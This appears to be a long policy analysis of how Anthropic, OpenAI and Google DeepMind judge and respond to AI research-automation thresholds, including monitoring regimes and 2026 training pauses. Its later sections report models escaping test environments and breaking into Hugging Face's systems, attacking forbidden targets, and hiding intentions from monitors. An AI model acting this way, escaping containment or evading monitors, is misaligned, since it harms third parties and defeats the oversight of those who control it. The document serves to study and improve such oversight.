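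Mowshowitz objects to the ruling on Mythos 5.2. METR had published an estimate of about 1.9, with values up to 3 possible, days before Anthropic issued a system card that did not declare the threshold met. He accuses the company of gaslighting its readers. The accusation is unfair if the card is about one model, but Anthropic invites the misunderstanding by applying a company-wide test to that model.

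He also complains more generally that such rulings are "ultimately a function of vibes". The company gathers data, sees that the new model is somewhat better than the last, and decides whether this crosses a line. He thinks the decisions are usually good, and he agreed with the same card's rulings on biological weapons and, tentatively, on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that nobody intended). But for biology he wants to know what higher score would have changed the answer. For automated research, Anthropic has at least published a threshold of two. It has not committed to which measurement must reach two, which leaves a lot of room for judgement when one measure gives 1.4 and another 1.97.

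It was reasonable for Anthropic to wait in July, when its best estimate was below two and it thought that estimate was probably too high. Its reasons for waiting are weaker for November. Mythos 5.2 could not replace the research staff, which is a good reason to find the replacement test unmet but is not evidence about the pace of progress.

### What the evidence supports, clause by clause

The acceleration test requires Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress in aggregate capabilities. The best public evidence is the 1.9-fold speed-up in AECI scores, which concerns well-specified tasks. The evidence for a doubling is therefore fairly good for the kind of work benchmarks cover and weaker for everything else. If models were improving twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers but only 1.3 times as fast at judging which research is worth doing, and both counted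 equally, the overall speed-up would be 1.65-fold, short of a doubling.

That pace must be double each of two baselines. One is the fastest extended rate Anthropic saw without significant AI help. METR's comparison period, from March 2024 to October 2025, gives an average rate. If the whole period counts as free of significant AI help, the fastest extended rate must be at least as high as that average, so using the fastest rate could lower the estimate of 1.9 but not raise it. This baseline therefore makes it harder to conclude that the doubling has already happened.

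The other baseline is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions, which could mean two things. In the strict sense, it is the rate the company would have now if it had no AI but kept its additional staff and chips. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, as Bot Mutiny reports METR guessed, AI has raised the pace by a factor of 1.67, less than the required two. In general, if the pace is k times the old one and AI caused a share s of the increase, the pace without AI is 1 + (1 − s)(k − 1), and k has to be at least twice that for the threshold to be crossed.

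| AI's share of the increase | Pace needed, compared with the old one |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2x |
| 80% | 2.67x |
| 60% | 6x |
| 50% or less | No pace is high enough |

Anthropic probably means twice the pace of an ordinary forecast, based on normal growth in staff and chips. On the strict reading, which requires twice the pace expected without AI, AI would account for the entire doubling, and the separate clause requiring a plausible link to automation would be redundant. With an ordinary forecast as the baseline, twice the old pace is enough, provided that the old pace is a good guide to what Anthropic would have expected. But 2x and 2.67x are far enough apart that Anthropic should specify which it requires.

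The clause about cause is the easiest to meet, because AI only has to be a plausible explanation for a substantial part of the doubling. METR's guess of 80% clearly meets it. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the share is less than half. Anthropic had a strong incentive to match its researchers' higher productivity with more chips for experiments, and those chips would account for some of the doubling.

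He uses Greenblatt's model, in which progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × chips^0.45. Suppose that AI triples the research labour a company would otherwise have, and that the company also triples its experiment chips beyond the usual growth. Progress in methods then speeds up threefold, with labour contributing a factor of 1.83 and chips a factor of 1.64. Because these factors multiply, a natural way to divide the credit is in proportion to the exponents, which gives labour 55%. If AI seemed to explain 80% of the acceleration before the chips were counted, it would now explain 55% of that, or about 44%.

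The main weakness of this argument is that Anthropic could have had an incentive to buy chips without obtaining them. It is also unclear what counts as a cause. If the company bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is still indirectly responsible for what those chips achieved. This hardly matters for the ruling, since 44% of a doubling is still a substantial part of it.

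Tadepalli's argument is a bigger problem for the last clause, which requires that further acceleration seem likely if the trend continues. When a better model speeds up research, the research produces a still better model. Adding chips does not lead to more chips in the same way, because the company has to keep finding money, electricity and suppliers for them. The more of the speed-up came from chips, the less reason there is to expect it to compound.

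METR tentatively found no significant bottleneck in sight, which supports the clause. By finding the acceleration test met, Anthropic has in effect told investors that it thinks greater acceleration is likely if the trend continues. That forecast is much more alarming than a doubled pace by itself. Outsiders are also less able to check it than any other part of the ruling, because the redactions cover Anthropic's forecasts for future models.

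### How sure a company has to be

Whether a company decides the threshold has been crossed can depend on its standard of proof as much as on the data. METR estimates that growth in AECI has sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If that interval is treated as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the index has been rising at at least twice its old rate. A company that declares a crossing only when it thinks one is more likely than not would answer no, while a company that has to declare a crossing unless it can rule one out would answer yes.

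Anthropic's 2024 policy came close to the second rule, because the company had to make a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. It could not have made that case for a doubled pace in August 2026, when its own private report described exceeding a factor of two as plausible. Under the current policy, the company has to observe or expect the doubling, and "expect" ordinarily means "think more likely than not". Doubt, which was a reason to treat the threshold as crossed under the 2024 policy, had therefore become a reason not to by August 2026.

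The other clauses have weaker standards. The link to automation only has to be plausible, and further acceleration only has to seem likely. Suppose a company thinks there is a 60% chance of a doubling, a 60% chance that AI caused most of it, and a 60% chance of further acceleration. If these are independent, the chance that all three are true is only 22%. The company should still find the test met, because it expects the doubling, finds the cause plausible and thinks further acceleration likely. Requiring confidence in all three at once would make the threshold almost impossible to cross until well into a takeoff.

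The right standard depends on how bad a late declaration is compared with a false alarm. If being late is four times as bad, the company should declare a crossing whenever it thinks the probability is above 20%, because at 20% the one-in-five risk of being late is as bad as the four-in-five risk of a false alarm. If both mistakes are equally bad, the right level is 50%. On this reasoning, a probability of 40% would justify a declaration for any company that thinks being late is at least one and a half times as bad as a false alarm.

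For a warning about rapid takeoff, declaring a crossing too late is probably much worse than declaring it too early. A company that declares too early spends money on security and testing it will probably need anyway, but if it declares too late, the next model may arrive before it has finished protecting the current one. Repeated false alarms could, however, teach governments and staff to ignore the next warning. A developer can reduce this problem by publishing a probability along with its answer. "We think there is a 40% chance that our pace has doubled" would be much more useful than "met" or "not met", and it would not be a false alarm if the pace later turned out to be 1.7 times its earlier level.

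### Who decides and what outsiders see

Anthropic decides for itself whether it has crossed its threshold. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report. According to The Next Web, the trust had not done so for the August report. Mowshowitz thinks it should at least request one next time. METR's reviews partly fill this gap, but a review demanded by the trust would not depend on management's willingness to arrange one.

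The share offering gave Anthropic mixed incentives. A company selling shares might not want to announce that its research has become dangerous enough to call for stronger safeguards, though it might also want to tell investors that its research is accelerating. The direction of any bias is therefore unclear, but a company with so much money at stake should not be the only judge of its own evidence.

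The Risk Report also includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment. The review is worth doing because a language model can catch arithmetic errors and gaps in an argument. But Claude is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer, since the question was whether models like Claude can be trusted.

The terms of access for METR's outside reviews have varied. METR (2026) published its review of the February report in an original version and an updated one, which accounted for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

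| Published | Part of the Risk Report reviewed | What METR saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Automated research, February | The report and some non-public material | METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| 20 October | Misalignment, August | The internal report only | A fairly lightweight review, with minor changes of wording after feedback |
| 5 November | Automated research, August | The private report and extensive internal data | METR found it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold |

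The November terms were better because METR saw the data behind the argument as well as the argument, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything important. METR's main findings show why access to the private version matters. A reviewer who had seen only "not yet by a factor of 2" could have questioned the methods but would not have known that Anthropic thought it might have crossed the threshold.

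All three reviews appeared after the rulings they concerned. The November review came about twelve weeks after the August report and sixteen weeks after the company assessed its models. If a takeoff had begun in July, the reviewers would have been assessing models that Anthropic had already replaced in its own research. Such reviews can improve the next ruling, and METR's criticism of the February report probably did. But to prevent a mistaken ruling, a reviewer would need to see the evidence before the company decides.

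Anthropic already calculates its pace and forecasts the results of future models, so it could send those figures to a reviewer every month instead of preparing a large package after each report. The reviewer could raise an alarm when an estimate first reached, for example, 1.7. This would also resolve part of the dispute over redactions, because the public would need to know only that a named outsider had seen the figures and agreed with the ruling.

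### Ratings at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 below High for self-improvement, but by November it had rated GPT-6.2 Astra High. Under its 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI, like Anthropic, therefore rules on whether its own models have crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's High rating means much less than Anthropic's finding. Even if the mid-career assistant in OpenAI's definition doubled what every researcher got done, overall progress would speed up by only 20 to 30%. OpenAI could therefore correctly rate a model High long before the company's pace of progress doubled, so the ratings don't show which company is further ahead in automating research.

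A model can also differ greatly from the engineer it is compared with. OpenAI's agents, working alone, fail at more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks, which no very good engineer would. But a researcher can start ten agents on ten tasks, do something else in the meantime and keep the four or five good results. This could help more than one reliable assistant would if checking the results takes little time, but most of the benefit disappears if each result takes an hour to check. A rating based on impact therefore depends on how much time researchers spend checking, which a test of the model alone cannot measure.

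Another weakness of the ratings is that OpenAI publishes them in system cards, which it issues when it releases a model. Its researchers can use the model before then, and internal use matters most for this threshold. Anthropic handled this better in its August report, which included a model it had no plans to release. Counting internal models raised the estimated speed-up at Anthropic, so leaving them out can change the result in a close case.

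Google DeepMind's evidence on Gemini 4 comes partly from real work at the company, where its models reliably complete only much shorter tasks than benchmarks imply. This is hard to reconcile with Gemini 4 having reached the company's automation level, which requires a model that can fully automate a research team's work. The evidence is less informative about the acceleration level, because staff who use AI for many short tasks may still get a lot more done.

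When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, critics objected that no outside evaluator had checked its self-improvement category. The biggest improvement in outside review since then has been at Anthropic, where METR spent eleven weeks with internal data. That assessment did not cover OpenAI, so the main source on why GPT-6.2 Astra is rated High and not Critical is OpenAI's own account.

An outside check is most valuable when a company finds that it has not reached a level. If a company wrongly rates a model High, it takes unnecessary precautions, and its own staff have good reason to point out the mistake. If it wrongly rates a model below High, work continues as usual and nobody outside has a reason to look again. OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's answer in August were both findings that a level had not been reached. OpenAI's next ruling will concern the Critical level, at which it has promised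 to halt development. To test that ruling properly, an outside evaluator would need access to OpenAI's internal research data before the ruling is made.

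## What developers have promised to do once the threshold is reached, and what they have done

When Anthropic found on 10 November that it had met its threshold, it had to keep publishing Risk Reports and, in some circumstances, would have to let an outsider review the next one. The finding did not automatically stop any of its work. OpenAI has promised to halt development at its Critical level, but one of its models has already reached that level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI released the model two days after announcing this.

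In the table, "binding" means that a company has said it will do something regardless of what others do. "Conditional" means that the promise depends on something else, usually what competitors do. An "aim" is a goal the company may miss without breaking its policy. The companies write these policies themselves and can change them.

| Developer | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Binding |
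| Anthropic | Publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses much greater risks than earlier ones | Binding |
| Anthropic | Have an outside expert review the Risk Report | Conditional on the report covering a model over the threshold and having heavy redactions |
| Anthropic | Delay development and deployment | Conditional on competitors |
| Anthropic | Security research, logging of all critical development work, alignment assessments | Aim |
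| OpenAI | At High, meet its High standard for security | Binding |
| OpenAI | At Critical, halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Binding |
| OpenAI | At Critical, keep adequate safeguards in place during development | Binding, though OpenAI may lower them if a competitor's are weaker |
| Google DeepMind | Protect models against theft, more strongly at the automation level | Conditional on other developers |
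| Google DeepMind | Review a safety case before release or large-scale internal use | Conditional on other developers |

### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

In its 2024 policy, Anthropic maintained a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic still had to put the required safeguards in place before deploying a model whose abilities had passed a threshold.

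Version 3.4 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's plans at the research threshold include ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also wants to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, and training data that conflicts with the values it wants its models to have. It will regularly assess whether Claude behaves as intended, partly by examining the model's internal workings. It wants its own testers to find more ways around its safeguards than all participants in its bug bounty programme combined.

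Most of these plans come from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". The company will publicly grade its progress and try to avoid weakening a goal just because it can't meet it. The logging is the most useful plan for a research automation threshold, because people could use the logs to reconstruct how AI systems had built a model even if nobody had followed the work as it happened. But AI would also do much of the searching through the logs, so a model that hid its behaviour from one monitor might also hide it from the AI doing the search.

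The recommendations for the industry are much stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this probably requires security around level 4 on the five-level scale from RAND, a US research institute. The developer should also be able to stop its chief executive from misusing its models. Because AI may by then be producing much of the evidence about its own safety, the developer should consider whether the AI has manipulated that evidence.

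Anthropic therefore recommends more protection than it promises to provide. It plans to research very strong security, but it could complete all of those projects without reaching level 4. The company acknowledges this, saying that it expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced on its own.

### The reporting duties

Risk Reports are the firmest part of the policy. In them, Anthropic must describe each threat and its safeguards, and explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors posing similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

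Anthropic must get outside review of a report if it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research automation threshold, and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version could not judge its conclusions. The reviewer gets a nearly complete copy within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment publicly. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. They can publish their disagreements and criticise the redactions, but they cannot stop Anthropic from using or releasing a model.

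Anthropic's acceleration test describes a company, but its review rule describes a model. Because the November finding rested on future models and the overall pace, Anthropic could argue that it has no highly capable model yet, so a report on its existing models needs no compulsory review. That would be a poor reading, because Anthropic intended the threshold and its definition of "highly capable" to match, but it should still say which models the finding applies to.

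Even if it does, the review may come late. Anthropic published its last Risk Report in mid-August, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. If the board receives it the day it is published, the reviewer could have until late March to comment, more than four months after the November finding. In the fast case considered earlier, the step from double to quadruple pace takes about that long.

The 30-day rule for internal models could produce an analysis sooner than the six-monthly Risk Report. It applies once Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. However, Anthropic writes this analysis itself, and outside review is compulsory only for Risk Reports. Outside review of the 30-day analysis would be more valuable than another review of a Risk Report, because it would cover a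 model that researchers had only recently started using.

### When Anthropic has promised to wait

Anthropic has promised to delay its work in two situations. In the first, it has built or is about to build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends if Anthropic loses its lead.

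Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead. If it needed five months to protect its model from theft, it would wait five months. If it needed twelve, it would wait until its lead was no longer significant, after perhaps seven months, and could then go ahead with the protection unfinished. Anthropic has therefore promised to wait only while its lead is significant, even if the safety work takes longer.

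In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must match or exceed those competitors' protection and delay its own work until it can. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind could both show that a hostile state was very unlikely to steal their models, and Anthropic could not, Anthropic would have to wait. But if a fourth company had a similar model and poor security, this promise would no longer apply.

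Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in that situation.

Neither case is likely to have applied in November 2026. To show that it had a clear lead, Anthropic would have needed good evidence about its competitors' unreleased models, which they keep secret. The second case would also have been difficult to establish. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August that his company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", which is not strong evidence that OpenAI had contained the risk.

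Secrecy weakens both promises, because a competitor can keep the conditions from being met by revealing nothing about its progress or safeguards. The same problem would arise if other developers made similar promises about Anthropic. They would need to know how fast its research was going and how well it had protected its models, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence about the speed of its research. Such promises would be more useful if the companies sent monthly figures in confidence to an evaluator they all trusted.

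### The argument for not stopping alone

Anthropic changed its policy because catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, it gives up its influence over the technology and its ability to study the strongest models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as telling Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

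This argument depends on how the careful company affects the others. Suppose it adds one point of catastrophic risk a year and two careless competitors add four each, for a total of nine. If the careful company's research has been cutting each competitor's risk by a quarter, stopping would remove its own point but raise each competitor's risk to about 5.3, for a total of about 10.7. But if competition from the careful company has been making the others rush, and each would add only three points without it, stopping would reduce the total to six. Anthropic's policy describes the first effect but not the second.

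The argument is also weaker for research automation than for biological weapons. A company that refuses to release a model that could help a terrorist achieves little if a competitor releases a similar one. But the company whose research accelerates first may be ahead of its competitors, in which case its decision to wait matters more than anyone else's. Anthropic recognises this in its promise for when it has a clear lead, but the promise requires so much evidence about competitors that it may never apply.

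Another problem is that any developer can use this reasoning. If three companies each believe the other two will continue, none of them stops, although all three might prefer to stop together. Anthropic responds by advocating rules that bind everyone. That is the right long-term solution, but it leaves open what a company should do if AI reaches the threshold before the rules are in place.

The old promise also gave staff a deadline for improving security, because the company couldn't train its next model until they had done so. People who wanted that model therefore had a reason to finish the security work. Anthropic hopes that public goals will have the same effect. They may have some effect, but a company that misses a goal only has to report an embarrassing failure, while missing the old requirement would have stopped its main business.

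Defenders of the change argue that the old promise was never as firm as people thought. An Anthropic insider's personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A critic commenting on the essay quotes an earlier account of such promises, which included delaying development "if needed". The critic thinks it would be strange to read into this an unwritten exception for when others did not delay.

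Both are partly right. The policy had an escape clause, but a reader could reasonably have expected Anthropic to use it only as a last resort. Anthropic gave up the promise because it worries that less careful developers would overtake one that paused, a situation it now writes "has not yet arisen". One benefit of the candour that GovAI welcomed is that governments now know they cannot rely on the company to stop.

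### OpenAI's duties at High and Critical

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to meet its High security standard once a model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI must then limit access to its models to the people who need it, require several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure, keep security staff on call around the clock and commission independent audits. These are sensible measures against theft, but they do little about a model that is already helping researchers build its successor.

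For models rated High in self-improvement, OpenAI requires no specific safeguards beyond security, although a separate rule requires a report on misalignment safeguards for models rated High in any category. For models rated High in cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misuse before release and against misalignment before large-scale internal use.

Rating GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement added no new security duty for OpenAI, which had been treating models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026 and so already had to meet the same security standard. The framework also sets no budget or deadline for the large investments that OpenAI wanted this level to prompt, so outsiders can't check whether the investments are on schedule.

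OpenAI promises to halt further development at the Critical threshold until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Specifying a safeguard can take much less time than building it, so this promise alone could allow development to resume before the safeguards exist. A separate rule partly closes this gap by requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

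OpenAI hasn't said what safeguards would be sufficient for self-improvement. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted in 2025 that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The framework's examples of safeguards are for High models. If a model became able to automate AI research now, the length of the halt would depend on a standard OpenAI hasn't written yet.

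OpenAI may also lower its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that this provision was new in the 2025 framework and that experts were divided over the framework's changes. OpenAI's earlier policy was not to release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk.

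OpenAI's exemption is narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI needs proof of a competitor's behaviour before it relaxes anything, whereas Anthropic needs proof before it has to delay, so only OpenAI's promise holds when nobody knows what competitors are doing. The weakness of OpenAI's version is that its leadership decides whether the safeguards suffice, and can do so without the Safety Advisory Group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

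### Google DeepMind's measures

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security around RAND's level 3 for a model that reaches the framework's acceleration level, and around level 4 for one that reaches its automation level. Roughly, level 3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, and level 4 is meant to stop ordinary operations by the most capable states. Stricter security at the automation level makes sense because anyone who stole a model that could replace a research team could use it to build something more dangerous.

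Before releasing a model that has reached one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards have made the risk acceptably low. For the research levels, it also reviews one before large-scale internal use. Covering internal use suits the danger better than covering only release, because a model does most of its AI research inside the company that built it.

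Google DeepMind presents its measures as recommendations for the industry and has written that adopting them may depend on whether other developers do the same. It has been less explicit than Anthropic about what it would do if they did not. METR lists conditions for halting development as a common element of safety policies, but it is unclear how much work those conditions would stop at any of the three companies.

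### From "cannot rule out" to release in 27 days

OpenAI's Critical level had its first test in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

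Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told the US government about the delay, and that it may have been the first leading AI company to commit to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks.

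Further tests removed most of the doubt. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks that exploit known software flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched it break out of a protected browser and take full control of a protected operating system.

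On 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra Critical and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It initially gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

The evidence for the safeguards was good but incomplete. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. But an attacker can try again, and if ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore also relied on automatic filters, closer monitoring of suspicious accounts and the limits on access.

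The tests of Astra's behaviour were more reassuring. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets nearby that they had no permission to attack. Without the usual safeguards, Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was better at hiding its intentions from monitors when told to. This weakened one of the company's main ways of checking models as it released its first Critical model.

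OpenAI had promised to halt development at Critical until it had specified suitable safeguards. It specified new controls on the day of the warning, paused the work that did not meet them and let other Astra work continue. It considered the safeguards ready by the time it formally declared the model Critical, so the declaration brought no halt, although the delays before it were substantial. In the framework, OpenAI also said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. It announced the rewrite only on 18 August and was still working on new rules at the end of September. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the rewrite to models approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

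The self-improvement halt has almost the same wording as the cybersecurity one. The cybersecurity case suggests that OpenAI will take a Critical finding seriously and act on early evidence, but also that "halt" can mean a partial pause while engineers bring each piece of work up to a new standard. Some work on the model continued in that case, and some probably would after a Critical finding on self-improvement too.

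The safeguards would not transfer as easily to self-improvement. OpenAI could make Astra refuse to write attacks and could limit the full version to trusted customers. At the Critical threshold for self-improvement, OpenAI's own researchers would be using the dangerous ability to build better models, which is their job. Refusals would block that work, and limits on public access would barely slow the feedback loop. Monitoring, secure computing environments and training the model not to exceed its instructions would still make the loop safer, but would not slow it.

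It would also be harder to tell when a model had crossed the research automation threshold. OpenAI had good evidence within weeks of whether a model could break into protected systems, but it has no comparable test for a superhuman research agent. Delays would also matter more. If AI progressed at five times its 2024 pace, the 27 days between the warning and the release of Astra would bring as much progress as four and a half months did in 2024.

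### The pauses at OpenAI

Most of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed incidents. The models that broke out of an OpenAI test environment in July also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks while it improved its security. The table lists this pause with the year's other interruptions.

| Period | What the company stopped | Reason |
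|---|---|---|
| Two weeks after the July incident | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | The break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating |
| From 7 August | OpenAI: work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | It could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity |
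| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access |
| At least six weeks, until January 2027 | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | To improve security and alignment |

None of OpenAI's reasons for the pauses was a finding about self-improvement, so the self-improvement threshold has not yet caused OpenAI to stop anything.

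The July incident also shows a weakness of tying safeguards to thresholds. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what it could do. A company that underestimates a model may also fail to recognize that the model has crossed a threshold, and so not apply the safeguards it promised.

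OpenAI responded by relying less on those estimates. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for any model at least as capable as Sol. The first stage examines the model's internal activity at every step and passes suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. This approach has a clear advantage for a research automation threshold because protection starts at a level that models have already passed, so nobody has to notice a takeoff first.

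Under the August procedure, an agent could continue for an hour after the first suspicious sign. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitors were to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm before they had to pause the run. Fortune also notes research showing that models' written reasoning, which the monitors examine along with other evidence, does not always reflect the models' real goals.

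OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, but had to pause again just over three weeks later. The September pause suggests that at least some of its containment was weaker than it had thought, even after the expensive work of the summer. This is a reason for caution about any announcement that safeguards are sufficient, including the one that accompanied Astra four days after the restart.

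OpenAI's October account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, supports that caution. OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its own defences. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (isolated computers simulated in software), new routes to the internet and ways for supposedly separate tasks to communicate. Finding these problems is a good result, but it also means that the quality of the containment depends on AI at least as good at attack as the models being contained.

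By November, OpenAI was training its frontier models without internet access. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes a system that automatically stops a job if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. The system can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The automatic stop is the bigger improvement because, for this kind of breach, it removes the half hour people take to decide what to do.

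These rules, set out in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, apply at each stage from research through internal use to release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argues that it should have to document the safety of every frontier run of reinforcement learning before continuing. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

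If OpenAI makes this a firm requirement, it could protect people better than the self-improvement threshold does, because a team would need a good argument before every large run, whether or not anyone had found that research was five times faster. The risk is that teams might write routine documents instead of stopping. The 2025 halt provision was still in the framework in November, and OpenAI should keep it in the revised version, because a safety case for one run does not show that the company can keep up with twenty faster ones.

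### Six weeks at Anthropic

Axios reports that in August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. On 30 November, twenty days after Anthropic found that its threshold had been met, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic had also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay.

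Version 3.4 lets Anthropic choose whether to delay outside the two cases where it has promised to, so the delay is evidence that the company will sometimes do more than it has promised. It is weaker evidence about what will happen next time, because Anthropic can also choose how long to wait.

The delay probably won't slow AI progress much. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during those weeks, and the delayed model will benefit from any better methods the researchers find. Competitors also keep working.

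This estimate measures only part of the delay's value. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a serious security problem, the next model will be safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. But protecting a model from a hostile state might take eighteen months, and six weeks is only about 8% of that, so the delay can help Anthropic finish work that is nearly done but can't make up for starting late.

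As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This targets the feedback loop directly by giving people time to examine a model before it helps build the next one. The delay should slow research only slightly. If a new model would make research 20% faster than the old one does, using the old model for two more weeks loses a little over two days of progress at the new pace.

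A fixed 14-day wait slows development proportionally more as progress speeds up. It adds up to a tenth of the time when a generation of improvement takes twenty weeks, and half when it takes four. The wait therefore suits a takeoff better than a report published every six months does. But the pressure to drop it will also grow as progress speeds up, and Anthropic has so far called it only an experiment.

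The usefulness of the 14-day wait depends on what Anthropic can learn in that time. METR had about two weeks with Claude Mythos 5.1 and had to rely mainly on Anthropic's own evidence. Anthropic's staff could use the wait to look for dangerous behaviour and compare the model's results with their forecasts, but they would need permission to extend it if they found something they didn't understand.

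## What law and proposed agreements would require at the threshold

A developer that crosses its research automation threshold today has no legal duty to slow down. But California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the European Union expects the same of companies that sign its Code of Practice. A promise about the threshold can therefore become enforceable if a company includes it in such a framework. Since July 2026, AI company employees, a think tank and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed going further.

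### What the law requires now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the new version can be weaker.

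New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the Californian law closely. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and they can show that they do so by following the voluntary Code of Practice. A company that signs the code promises to write a framework, follow it and send the EU's AI Office every revision with an explanation.

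| Rule | Internal use | AI research automation | Must a company follow its framework? | If it rewrites the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Covered | Not named | Yes | It must publish the new version and its reasons |
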